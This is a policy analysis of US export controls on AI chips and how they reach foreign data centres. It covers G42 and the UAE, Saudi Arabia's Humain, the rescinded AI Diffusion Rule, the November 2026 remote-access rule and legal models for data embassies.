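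BIS wrote in its explanation of the July rule that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they must apply for approval to keep their place on the list. Under the binding text, however, the approval expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. That text doesn't mention nationality, so read literally, it would require BIS to act even if G42 became a U.S. company.

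The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that BIS never defined what it means to become a US company. Export control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such language (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026). Becoming a US company could mean incorporating in a US state, selling a majority stake to Americans, or putting the most sensitive parts of the business under a separate US-controlled board. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. G42 says it will comply with all applicable requirements, and declined to comment further.

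EnterpriseAM considers several possible motives. BIS may have wanted a way out if chips or know-how leaked to China, or something to trade in the next round of talks about Emirati investment. The Trump administration may also want a government stake, like the one it took in Intel. A deadline only nine months away fits all of these motives, and BIS's power to refuse renewal gives Washington leverage in any case.

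Becoming an American company would make G42 less appealing to customers. It sells "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa, including through digital embassies, on the promise that customers keep legal control of what they run. If G42 were American, US authorities with a warrant could demand its customers' data, the same risk Microsoft admitted to in France. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that US ownership would "fatally compromise the core pitch".

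The UAE has some leverage too. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake own stakes in G42 and want it to keep getting chips. Emirati investors have also put money into Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and the administration would not want to lose that investment.

### What the published terms leave out

The July rule controls who receives the chips. Once a company is on the list, the rule doesn't limit how many chips it may import, how large a model it may train or what it may run. The company also doesn't have to tell BIS when it starts a large training run. Separate US restrictions on particular uses and users still apply, but the list adds none.

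The July rule gives US officials fewer chances to ask questions about deals. An exporter that applies for a licence has to tell BIS about the deal, and BIS can attach conditions, as it did in November 2025. BIS expects about 50 fewer applications a year under the rule. Morgan Lewis notes that some UAE companies already built security and anti-diversion systems to meet the conditions of earlier approvals, and it expects US officials to want similar systems from other companies. The July rule doesn't set out those conditions.

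The published terms do not cover model safety. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls the framework a benchmark for "securing AI models, semiconductors and data", which refers to preventing theft and misuse by outsiders. Neither government has published a requirement to test a model before release, report an accident or give notice of a training run. Unlike the US–UK deal, the published terms include no cooperation between AI testing institutes.

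The published terms don't restrict how the UAE's own agencies use AI either. The army, the police and the intelligence services can import chips without a licence, provided they count as government agencies. Some agencies will also use American models. OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi in 2026 that include public-sector uses (Lee, 2026: *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). OpenAI can refuse to let its models do certain work, but a developer can't do this when an agency downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own chips.

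BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to stop sensitive goods being diverted. The officer might catch a missing shipment, but no published term gives the officer, or anyone else, a right to enter a data centre, read the operator's logs or examine a model.

### Construction and deliveries

The campus is behind the schedule G42 gave in early 2026. Xiao expected the first American chips within a couple of months and then another 200 to 500 megawatts of capacity every quarter. In May, Al Otaiba said the first chips had arrived and the first 200 megawatts would come online "very soon". In September, Reuters reported that the 200 megawatts were still due by the end of the year.

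The 35,000 chips that G42 could buy under the November 2025 approval would not have filled even that first block. Heim's estimate implies about two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, so they would use roughly 70 megawatts. Since July 2026, G42 has not needed a licence for the remaining chips.

The other four gigawatts are still being redesigned. After Iranian strikes on data centres in the Gulf, officials began planning to spread the capacity across several sites, some of them underground, according to Reuters' sources. The first phase is going ahead with extra protection, and G42 says work on the campus is progressing as planned. Dispersing the campus would make it harder to destroy, but it would also give officials more places to visit when they check where the chips are.

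### The Saudi arrangement

Saudi Arabia has a looser version of the same bargain. In November 2025, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington, the two governments announced an AI memorandum that would give the kingdom American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2025). The crown prince also raised Saudi investment commitments in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. Asked about the memorandum, the White House said it had no further details, Kelley reported in *U.S. and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement*. The governments' *Joint Statement* (2025) on their Strategic AI Partnership covers chips, applications, data centres, skills and investment, but doesn't mention security standards for data centres, model safety or inspection.

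The November 2025 approvals let Humain and G42 buy the same number of chips, on the same undisclosed conditions. But Saudi Arabia has no equivalent of the UAE's list, so Humain, unlike G42, still needs a licence to import advanced chips. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template if Washington offers other Gulf states similar treatment.

Humain's existing systems are small. Its cloud service runs on Nvidia chips and already handles work for the Saudi government, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026), and it also has AMD chips in use. In October 2026, Humain expanded its Nvidia order to as much as 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips, with deliveries planned from late 2026. One 50-megawatt block is for a US customer that Humain hasn't named. Nebius, a cloud company, signed a preliminary agreement to rent up to 50 megawatts from late 2027, making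 it Humain's first major foreign customer, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Humain wants 3 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. It signed financing deals in November to help pay for the expansion, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

### Are the deals a good idea?

The Gulf deals serve the Trump administration's aim of exporting American AI technology. A government that fills its data centres with Nvidia chips and hires US cloud companies to run them will find it expensive to switch. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls the approach "Compute Diplomacy". American developers also get Gulf energy and capital. Al Otaiba says that the UAE is "all in on American tech" and isn't hedging.

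Supporters also argue that China would supply the Gulf if the United States refused. This argument was weak in 2025 because China was short of AI chips, but it will become stronger if Chinese output grows. The UAE's promise to cut AI ties with China may matter more to Washington than denying China those sales, since G42 and its partners will hold some of America's best chips, and perhaps its best models.

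The most common objection is that the chips will help China anyway. BIS concedes in the July rule that illicit procurement networks might exploit the UAE's favourable status and its huge ports and airports. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that smuggling is already a large problem worldwide. Removing racks from a campus where American companies work would be hard to hide, but a Chinese company renting the chips through a front company would be much harder to spot. Detecting it would depend on the operator having good know-your-customer checks. The November 2026 rule targets this kind of remote use.

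Another objection is that too much compute would end up abroad. To use the campus, developers would have to keep copies of their model weights in Abu Dhabi, where a foreign government could pressure the staff or take over the buildings. BIS says the July rule won't compromise the build-up of data centres in the United States, but the rule sets no cap on what goes to the UAE. The danger is mostly hypothetical for now because most of the campus hasn't been built.

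Critics also worry about surveillance. The man who oversees the UAE's national security also controls the company building the campus. The published terms don't bar the UAE government from using the chips to monitor residents or dissidents. Unpublished terms might forbid this, but neither the US nor the UAE has said that they do.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, has objected to MGX's favourable treatment. The firm made a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, which has ties to the Trump family. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC story, Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the rule and its national security risks. The payment doesn't prove that MGX bought better treatment. But the rule lets the commerce secretary add a company to the list on broad grounds without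 publishing his reasons, so people outside the government would find it hard to detect favouritism.

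## How does US export law reach data centres in other countries?

US export law reaches foreign data centres through the chips inside them. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces, cover an advanced American chip for its whole working life, whoever buys it and wherever it ends up. For years BIS controlled who could receive the chips, while Chinese companies rented large numbers of them in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers and operators have also needed a licence for chips in any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a modest amount of computing power.

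### How the rules follow a chip

The EAR cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, where an item gets a new user or a new use within the same foreign country. If a Singaporean firm buys Nvidia servers, selling them to a firm in Jakarta is a re-export, and selling them to another firm in Singapore is an in-country transfer. Either sale can need a US licence, depending on the item, the destination, the user and the use, even if no American takes part.

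The EAR can also cover products made abroad. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but the "foreign direct product rule" covers them because their production depends on US technology. A foreign-made chip stays covered after a foreign company builds it into a server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Breaking these rules can be expensive. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for shipping about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and car software to Huawei without a licence, according to BIS's *News and Updates*. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million for sending machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a restricted company in China.

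A rule that follows a product around the world doesn't fit easily under either the territorial or the nationality principle of jurisdiction. In practice, foreign companies obey because BIS can fine them or put them on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters can't supply without a licence. A data centre operator that needs new chips every few years can hardly risk being listed.

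BIS began restricting advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the controls a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Exporters then needed a licence for any advanced chip intended for an entity whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. That group contains the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing*, 2026). So a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary couldn't buy H100s for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur unless the exporter had a licence.

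### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before Trump took office, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have controlled advanced chips going to every country, with terms that depended on which of three tiers the country was in.

The top tier was the United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, whose companies could import chips fairly freely. The bottom tier was the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, which could expect to be refused chips. All other countries, including Brazil, Singapore, Poland and the UAE, were in the middle tier and got a quota.

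By default, each middle-tier country could receive up to 790 million TPP in total from 2025 through 2027, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). That is about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP per chip. A government could get up to twice as much if it committed to protecting the chips in line with US security interests. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, about 1,700 advanced GPUs, needed no licence.

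Data centre companies could apply for approved status, which let them build abroad without a separate licence for each shipment. But BIS barred approved operators from allied countries from putting more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the top tier of countries, and required them to give 60 days' notice before moving chips to another country or building in a new one. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations still included these conditions in August 2026.

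The rule would also have required exporters to get a licence before sending abroad the weights of closed models (those whose weights aren't published) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025).

The aim was to keep the most important data centres in the United States and allied countries while still selling chips widely. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that the world's AI should run "on American rails". The quotas also gave governments that wanted another 790 million TPP a reason to make security promises to Washington. Critics said the tiers insulted friendly countries and would send them to Chinese suppliers.

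The Trump administration agreed with the critics. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule. It argued in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled American innovation. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

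The Gulf deals show how much difference this made. Nvidia's B300, the GPU in a GB300, has a TPP of about 54,000, so the 35,000 GB300s that Washington let G42 buy in November 2025 total about 1.9 billion TPP. That first approval for a single company exceeds what the whole UAE could have received in three years under the doubled quota.

The rescission also removed the control on model weights. The United States now restricts the chips sent to a data centre in Abu Dhabi more tightly than the closed model a developer copies onto them.

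### Renting instead of buying

The Diffusion Rule's quotas would have limited how many chips Chinese companies could rent abroad by limiting how many were there. Without the quotas, US export rules lacked this indirect limit.

The gap came from old BIS advice on cloud computing. In 2009, and again in 2014, BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export takes place only if something moves or someone discloses technology or source code, and running a calculation for a customer involves neither. The consultancy TIMEWELL notes that, under the 2009 advice, a provider didn't need to ask for its customer's nationality. The advice probably seemed harmless in 2009, when no one was renting computers to train frontier AI models.

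After the 2022 and 2023 controls, Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips but apparently could still rent them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In one reported case, engineers from a Chinese company carried 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia and used American chips in data centres there to develop models to take home (Mondaq's *Post-Recission*).

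The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across South-East Asia. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that Megaspeed allegedly used regional subsidiaries to pass more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments to Chinese firms. The company denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspections. Indonesian officials who raided its local subsidiary found server racks with no GPUs in them, which suggests that the chips were never installed there.

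According to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, after the disclosure of his affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China.

The Megaspeed case mixes up two accusations. Sending the chips to China would be smuggling, which was already illegal. But most of the industry thought it was legal to keep them in South-East Asia and rent them to Alibaba or ByteDance.

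### The November 2026 rule

BIS announced *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November, four days after Huang resigned. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November, and the public can comment until mid-January 2027. The text uses "SI" (super intelligence) where earlier rules used "AI", but the definitions of the controlled chips haven't changed.

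The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or servers that contain them, if the supplier knows that they are going to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that gives companies from the listed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The nationality of the data centre's owner makes no difference. BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule isn't a ban. Since January 2026, BIS has also reviewed some sales to China itself case by case. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, eligible for this review.

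BIS adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading customers across them. Data centres are linked if they share resources and balance work between them as one system, and a digital link is enough. BIS also counts indirect use. If a Japanese company rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, BIS treats that as access for the Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight.

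Before selling to a foreign data centre, a supplier must get information about the centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of its customers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows about a forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. "Knowledge" already includes awareness of a high probability of such a use, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking.

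The duty to get a licence continues after delivery. If a data centre starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies a year after its chips arrive, BIS treats the new use as an in-country transfer, and whoever holds the chips must get a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing them.

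Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue doing so. This transition period applies to those providing a "significant volume" of compute, a term BIS doesn't define. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests reading it to include anything above 12 million TPP.

BIS made one exception to the threshold, for commercial recommender systems that rank or suggest products and content, such as TikTok's feed. The operator may use the chips only for that purpose, the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and the system can't generate text, images or software.

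The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are, because BIS thinks these countries pose a higher risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add more countries. Buyers that are headquartered in the US or have a US ultimate parent don't need this licence, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), each report lists the companies involved and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

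The two requirements work separately, as some invented cases show:

| Data centre that wants H100s | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia, no Chinese customers | Yes, because of the country |
| US-owned, in Malaysia, no Chinese customers | No, but the supplier reports monthly |
| US-owned, in Malaysia, rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Yes, because of the customer |
| French-owned, in France, rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Yes, because of the customer |
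| French-owned, in France, rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company and 2,000 to French ones | No |
| French-owned, in France, rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company and none to anyone else | Yes, on BIS's reading of the 2023 controls |
| In Texas, rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | No, because nobody has exported the chips |

The Texas case is the strangest result because the November rule pushes Chinese customers out of data centres in friendly countries but not out of those in the United States, which holds most of the world's AI compute. One possible defence is that American authorities can search a data centre in Texas, though they would first need a reason to.

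### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

The threshold equals about 758 H100s (12,000,000 divided by 15,832), but far fewer of Nvidia's newer chips reach it. Three GB300 racks of 72 chips each stay just under the threshold and a fourth goes well over, so a Chinese company can rent up to three of these racks in one place before the new control applies.

TPP can be turned into training compute. It is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, a common format for training, 12 million TPP is:

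12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

Chips never run at peak speed for a whole training run because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. Assume they average 40% of peak for a year, which has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds:

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 3.15 × 10⁷ × 0.4 ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is just under 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The match is probably a coincidence. With 8-bit arithmetic, the peak speed doubles, and a year's work at the same efficiency would total about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the EU threshold.

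BIS's threshold of 12 million TPP is very low by frontier standards. A customer with that much computing power would need more than 50 years to match the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4. The threshold is also less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy each year without a licence, although that limit counted chips sold and the new one counts access.

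The threshold should therefore be fairly effective at stopping Chinese companies from secretly training frontier models in third countries, if operators identify their customers correctly. It is less effective at stopping inference. The rule counts access at one data centre or one linked group, so a Chinese company could apparently rent three racks from each of ten unrelated operators. Those racks would be very poorly suited to training a large model, and connecting the sites to pool their work would make them "linked", but they would work well enough for inference. BIS can close some of these gaps by notifying particular companies that they need a licence, but it would first have to notice the pattern.

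### Does BIS have the authority?

The rule is awkward for BIS, which for years told companies the opposite. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS advice that the service of providing computational capacity "would not be subject to the EAR". BIS had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026. It has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

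TIMEWELL says that the bill would leave the definition of "export" unchanged and create a separate category called remote access. WilmerHale sees BIS's support for the bill as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law.

BIS responds that it is still regulating chips, because a licence covers the export of a chip or a change in its use, and renting it to a Chinese company is such a change. This argument has some force, since the EAR already restricted some items because of what the recipient would do with them. Asking Congress for a clearer power also doesn't prove that an agency had none. The argument is weakest where BIS demands a licence from a foreign operator that bought its chips legally, hasn't moved them and is only selling a service. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

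BIS also says that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" always covered chips in a data centre where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* mocks the claim as a retroactive ban on a business that many companies believed was legal. BIS can point to the words of the 2023 rule, but it had given companies little reason to read them this way. I think a court would be more sympathetic to the new control than to the backdated one.

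The administration was divided as well. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had publicly blamed Lutnick's Commerce Department for delaying action against Megaspeed. Trump defended Lutnick and said both views of China were acceptable. BIS, which is part of the Commerce Department, will decide on licences under a rule it didn't write, and its decisions will matter more than the rule's wording.

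### How South-East Asia responded

Singapore's government said within hours that it was studying the rule, talking to affected companies and engaging US authorities, including on "trusted access" for Singaporean firms. It also said it didn't condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' laws. But its home affairs ministry has complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its own investigations into suspected false declarations about server purchases, despite repeated requests.

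Singapore has reasons to be unhappy with the US export rules. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can import chips for their Singapore data centres without the country licence, while a Singaporean competitor has to apply for one. The Straits Times calls this a two-tier environment. BIS will decide Singapore's applications case by case, whereas the UAE gets a presumption of approval for recipients that aren't on its approved list. The UAE negotiated its terms and promised huge investments, while the US set Singapore's terms by rule.

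Malaysia had already tightened its own controls in July 2025 by requiring permits for high-performance US-made AI chips entering or leaving the country, according to Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*. In the week before the US rule came out, Malaysia's trade ministry was checking with customs whether companies had re-exported imported chips. The trade minister also said data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

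Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country was prepared for the rule and would scrutinise data centres more closely, because it didn't want to be a transit point for US goods going to China. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its effects on investment.

BIS also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and it lists import restrictions, wider licence requirements and a downgrade in export status as possible penalties. The threat may work, since Malaysian and Thai officials were already promising tougher checks. It could also encourage the region to buy Chinese hardware, once China has chips to spare.

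### What US officials can now see

The November rule should make it much easier to find out who owns a data centre's customers. An operator in Johor that once needed only a customer's name and credit card now has to check whether the customer has a Chinese parent or controlling shareholder, and show its supplier that it does so. BIS can then ask the supplier for those records. Neither company has to send BIS a monthly customer list, so BIS will learn about a suspicious customer only by asking, from a company that reports itself or from a licence application.

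The monthly reports will give BIS the type and quantity of advanced chips going to American companies in the five countries. They won't show who rents the chips or what anyone does with them.

Both kinds of information depend on honest paperwork. A front company could pass the operator's checks, and a supplier would see only the result. Location checks built into the chips would help catch smuggled hardware but wouldn't expose a front company.

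BIS can't tell from any of this whether the work itself is dangerous. A Singaporean developer with no Chinese ties could rent 50,000 H100s in Malaysia and train a model that can help people make biological weapons, and the rule wouldn't require it to test the model, give notice of the training run or report an accident. The same developer could run into trouble for training a harmless translation model on 800 chips for a company in Shanghai. BIS cites weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks as reasons for the rule, but the rule addresses those risks only by restricting which countries' companies get the compute.

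Judging by published accounts of the rule, BIS could also require a Malaysian operator to report very large training runs as a condition of its licence. It would have less opportunity to ask the same of American cloud companies, which don't need the country licence and will probably run many of the region's largest data centres.

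## How does a data embassy work, and can it hold an AI system?

A data embassy is a set of servers that a state keeps in another country. The host government gives up some authority over the servers by promising to keep its officials away from them. So far, governments have used data embassies mainly to back up public records. A data embassy could also hold an AI system, but the existing agreements fit AI poorly and would make it hard for the host to stop a dangerous model.

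### The Estonia–Luxembourg agreement

Estonia's government depends heavily on digital records and came under large-scale cyberattack in 2007, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026). It wanted to keep a copy of its essential data abroad. A 2014 trial with Microsoft's public cloud didn't give it enough control, Euronews (2019) reports, so it signed a treaty with Luxembourg in June 2017. An e-Estonia factsheet (2020) lists ten datasets for backup, including the land, business and population registries and the court system's files.

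The full treaty is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du Agreement between the Grand Duchy* (2017), the bill to approve it in Luxembourg's parliament. The "premises" are a dedicated space in a data centre, which Luxembourg provides in working order. The two governments' IT authorities agree on the rent, and in 2019 Estonia was paying €200,000 to €300,000 a year.

Article 3 makes the premises inviolable. Luxembourg's police, soldiers, judges and administrators may not enter without approval from Estonia's authorised representative, and no court can order a search or seizure there. Luxembourg may presume approval in a fire, or in another emergency that could endanger safety and needs immediate protective measures.

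Luxembourg must also protect the premises from intrusion and damage to the same standard as its own (Article 4). Its government told parliament that this meant meeting NATO's standards for physical security.

Article 5 gives Estonia's equipment and software licences immunity from legal process, so a company that Estonia owed money couldn't get a Luxembourg court to seize the servers. Article 6 treats everything Estonia stores there as state archives, which are also inviolable. Estonia may encrypt its communications, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict them.

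In return, Estonia must not use the premises in ways incompatible with the treaty's purpose or with international law (Article 7). The treaty gives Luxembourg no right to inspect the premises to check that Estonia complies.

If the governments can't settle a dispute, it goes to three arbitrators, whose decision is binding. Each government appoints one, and those two choose a third from another country. If the tribunal is still incomplete three months after the request for arbitration, either government can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint the missing arbitrators.

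Either government can leave the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then hand the archives and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If Luxembourg can't identify one, perhaps because another country has occupied Estonia, it must guard the archives and equipment as it would its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia can take them.

The treaty transfers no territory to Estonia, and no clause applies Estonian law inside the room, although Siim Sikkut, then Estonia's chief information officer, described the site to Euronews as "our territory, our jurisdiction". Luxembourg's parliament can still pass laws about data centres, but Luxembourg officials can't enter this one to enforce them.

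### Why the Vienna Convention wasn't enough

The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations already protects an embassy's premises, meaning buildings or parts of buildings used for the mission, and its archives, wherever they are. Estonia could have argued that its servers held archives and therefore needed no new treaty.

Neither government wanted to rely on that argument. Their treaty's preamble calls the Convention "not sufficient" for hosting data, and Luxembourg's government told parliament that the site was not legally an embassy and that the Convention did not apply. In Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Laura Kask, an Estonian lawyer who has written about the project, says Estonia "didn't want to be the first to go to court" over the question. In the same publication, Professor Ian Walden doubts that the Convention's rules could be enforced, since much would depend on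 whether the host treated a server rack like a consular post.

Lawyers are more confident that the law protects a data embassy's data than that it protects the room holding the servers. In *Inviolability in the digital era*, Raab-Gray and Marelli (2025) examine this for international organisations, whose protections resemble those of embassies. They think dedicated servers in a rented part of a data centre could arguably count as premises, though no one has explicitly endorsed this. Space on a commercial cloud's shared servers probably couldn't. The data should count as archives in both cases, even when a cloud company processes it, as long as the organisation keeps some control over it.

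They base this partly on the Tehran hostages case, in which the International Court of Justice found Iran in continuing breach of the rule on archives while militants held the US embassy's documents. They infer that an owner doesn't need exclusive control to keep the protection. On this view, police might lawfully enter a hall of shared servers but couldn't read a foreign state's files there. Both authors work for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which holds sensitive data about victims of war and benefits from a broad reading of the rule. No court appears to have decided the question for a data embassy.

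### Monaco's version

Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in July 2021. The Government of Monaco's *The Principality and the Grand Duchy Linked by a New Bilateral Agreement* (2021) calls the site an "e-Embassy". Luxembourg's government again told parliament that the site was not an embassy. According to Digital Watch's *Rethinking the digital embassy concept*, Jovan Kurbalija also objects to the label because a protected data vault doesn't represent a country or negotiate for it.

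Luxembourg's treaty with Monaco, in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation de l’Accord entre le Grand-Duché de Luxembourg* (2022), differs from its treaty with Estonia in ways that could matter for AI. It allows Monaco's judicial authorities to enter the premises, so a Monegasque judge could have the servers examined. It protects data that Monaco holds in exercising its powers as a sovereign state, which would probably not cover a commercial chatbot. Luxembourg must also normally give six months' notice before it sells the premises or changes the company that manages them.

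The emergency exception is narrower too. Luxembourg may presume consent only if someone has to enter to protect the premises themselves.

### Saudi Arabia's draft law

A host country can also offer these protections through its own legislation, without negotiating a full treaty with each customer. Bahrain passed a law that lets foreign customers keep data in its cloud centres under their own country's law. The Asian Business Law Institute (2024) treats Bahrain's statute and Luxembourg's treaties as the two main models in operation.

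Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a more ambitious draft, the Global AI Hub Law, in April 2025. A hub would be a whole data centre or a physically separate part of one, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). There would be three kinds, which Meenagh, Koroleva and Imam (2025), in *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies With Publication of Draft Global AI Hub*, describe as follows:

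| Hub | Who runs it | Who uses it | Whose law governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, under a treaty with Saudi Arabia | That government alone | That country's |
| Extended | An operator with agreements with the Saudi authorities and a foreign government | The operator and its users | That country's |
| Virtual | A service provider approved by the Saudi authorities | The provider's customers | That of a designated foreign state |

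The virtual hub differs most from the Estonian model because ordinary companies could use it. Under the draft, the governing law is that of the state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated, according to Al Tamimi & Company (2025). For example, a French court could order a French company to disclose data it kept in a virtual hub in Riyadh.

Saudi courts and officials would mostly assist the foreign court by helping enforce its final orders, but could intervene if the activity threatened the kingdom's vital interests, according to Bird & Bird's *KSA*. The Council of Ministers could also end any arrangement to protect safety, national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations ended. Pinsent Masons notes that the law would then continue to apply for at least 120 days so customers could move their data. For private and extended hubs, the treaty with the foreign government would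 set how long the privileges lasted.

The draft doesn't regulate AI despite its title, as CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* points out. If Saudi Arabia designated a country with no AI law, a developer incorporated there might be able to train a model in a virtual hub without either country's law requiring a safety test. Saudi Arabia could prevent this by choosing carefully which countries to designate.

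The draft hasn't become law, as far as published accounts show. The World Economic Forum still described it as a draft in May 2026, more than a year after the consultation closed.

### G42's digital embassies

G42, the Abu Dhabi company building the 5-gigawatt campus, began offering "Digital Embassies" in January 2026. According to G42, a customer state would keep sovereignty over whatever it runs abroad. The UAE and the customer state would first agree whose law applies. Core42, G42's cloud company, would then enforce the customer's rules through its Greenshield controls, which cover access, security, auditing and continuity of service.

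A company can't make a building inviolable, so the offer depends on governments signing agreements. A UAE assistant foreign minister endorsed it, but the endorsement doesn't bind other host countries. Core42 also has clusters in North America and Europe, where the UAE can't promise that local police will stay out. G42's position is also uncertain, because its US chip approval expires in April 2027 unless Washington renews it.

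G42 mentioned "discussions with partner countries" but did not name any government that had signed, and none appears to have publicly signed since. Its February 2026 agreement with Vietnamese companies, announced through PR Newswire (2026), is for infrastructure inside Vietnam. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) describes the plan as part of G42's commercial ambitions for its data centres.

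Greenshield also conflicts with some standard advice. *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026), a guide for governments from the Tony Blair Institute think tank, recommends that a state never delegate control of its encryption, user identities, access or auditing. Core42 would run controls in several of these areas. The arrangement might be acceptable if the customer held the encryption keys and could check the logs itself, but G42's announcement doesn't specify who would hold the keys.

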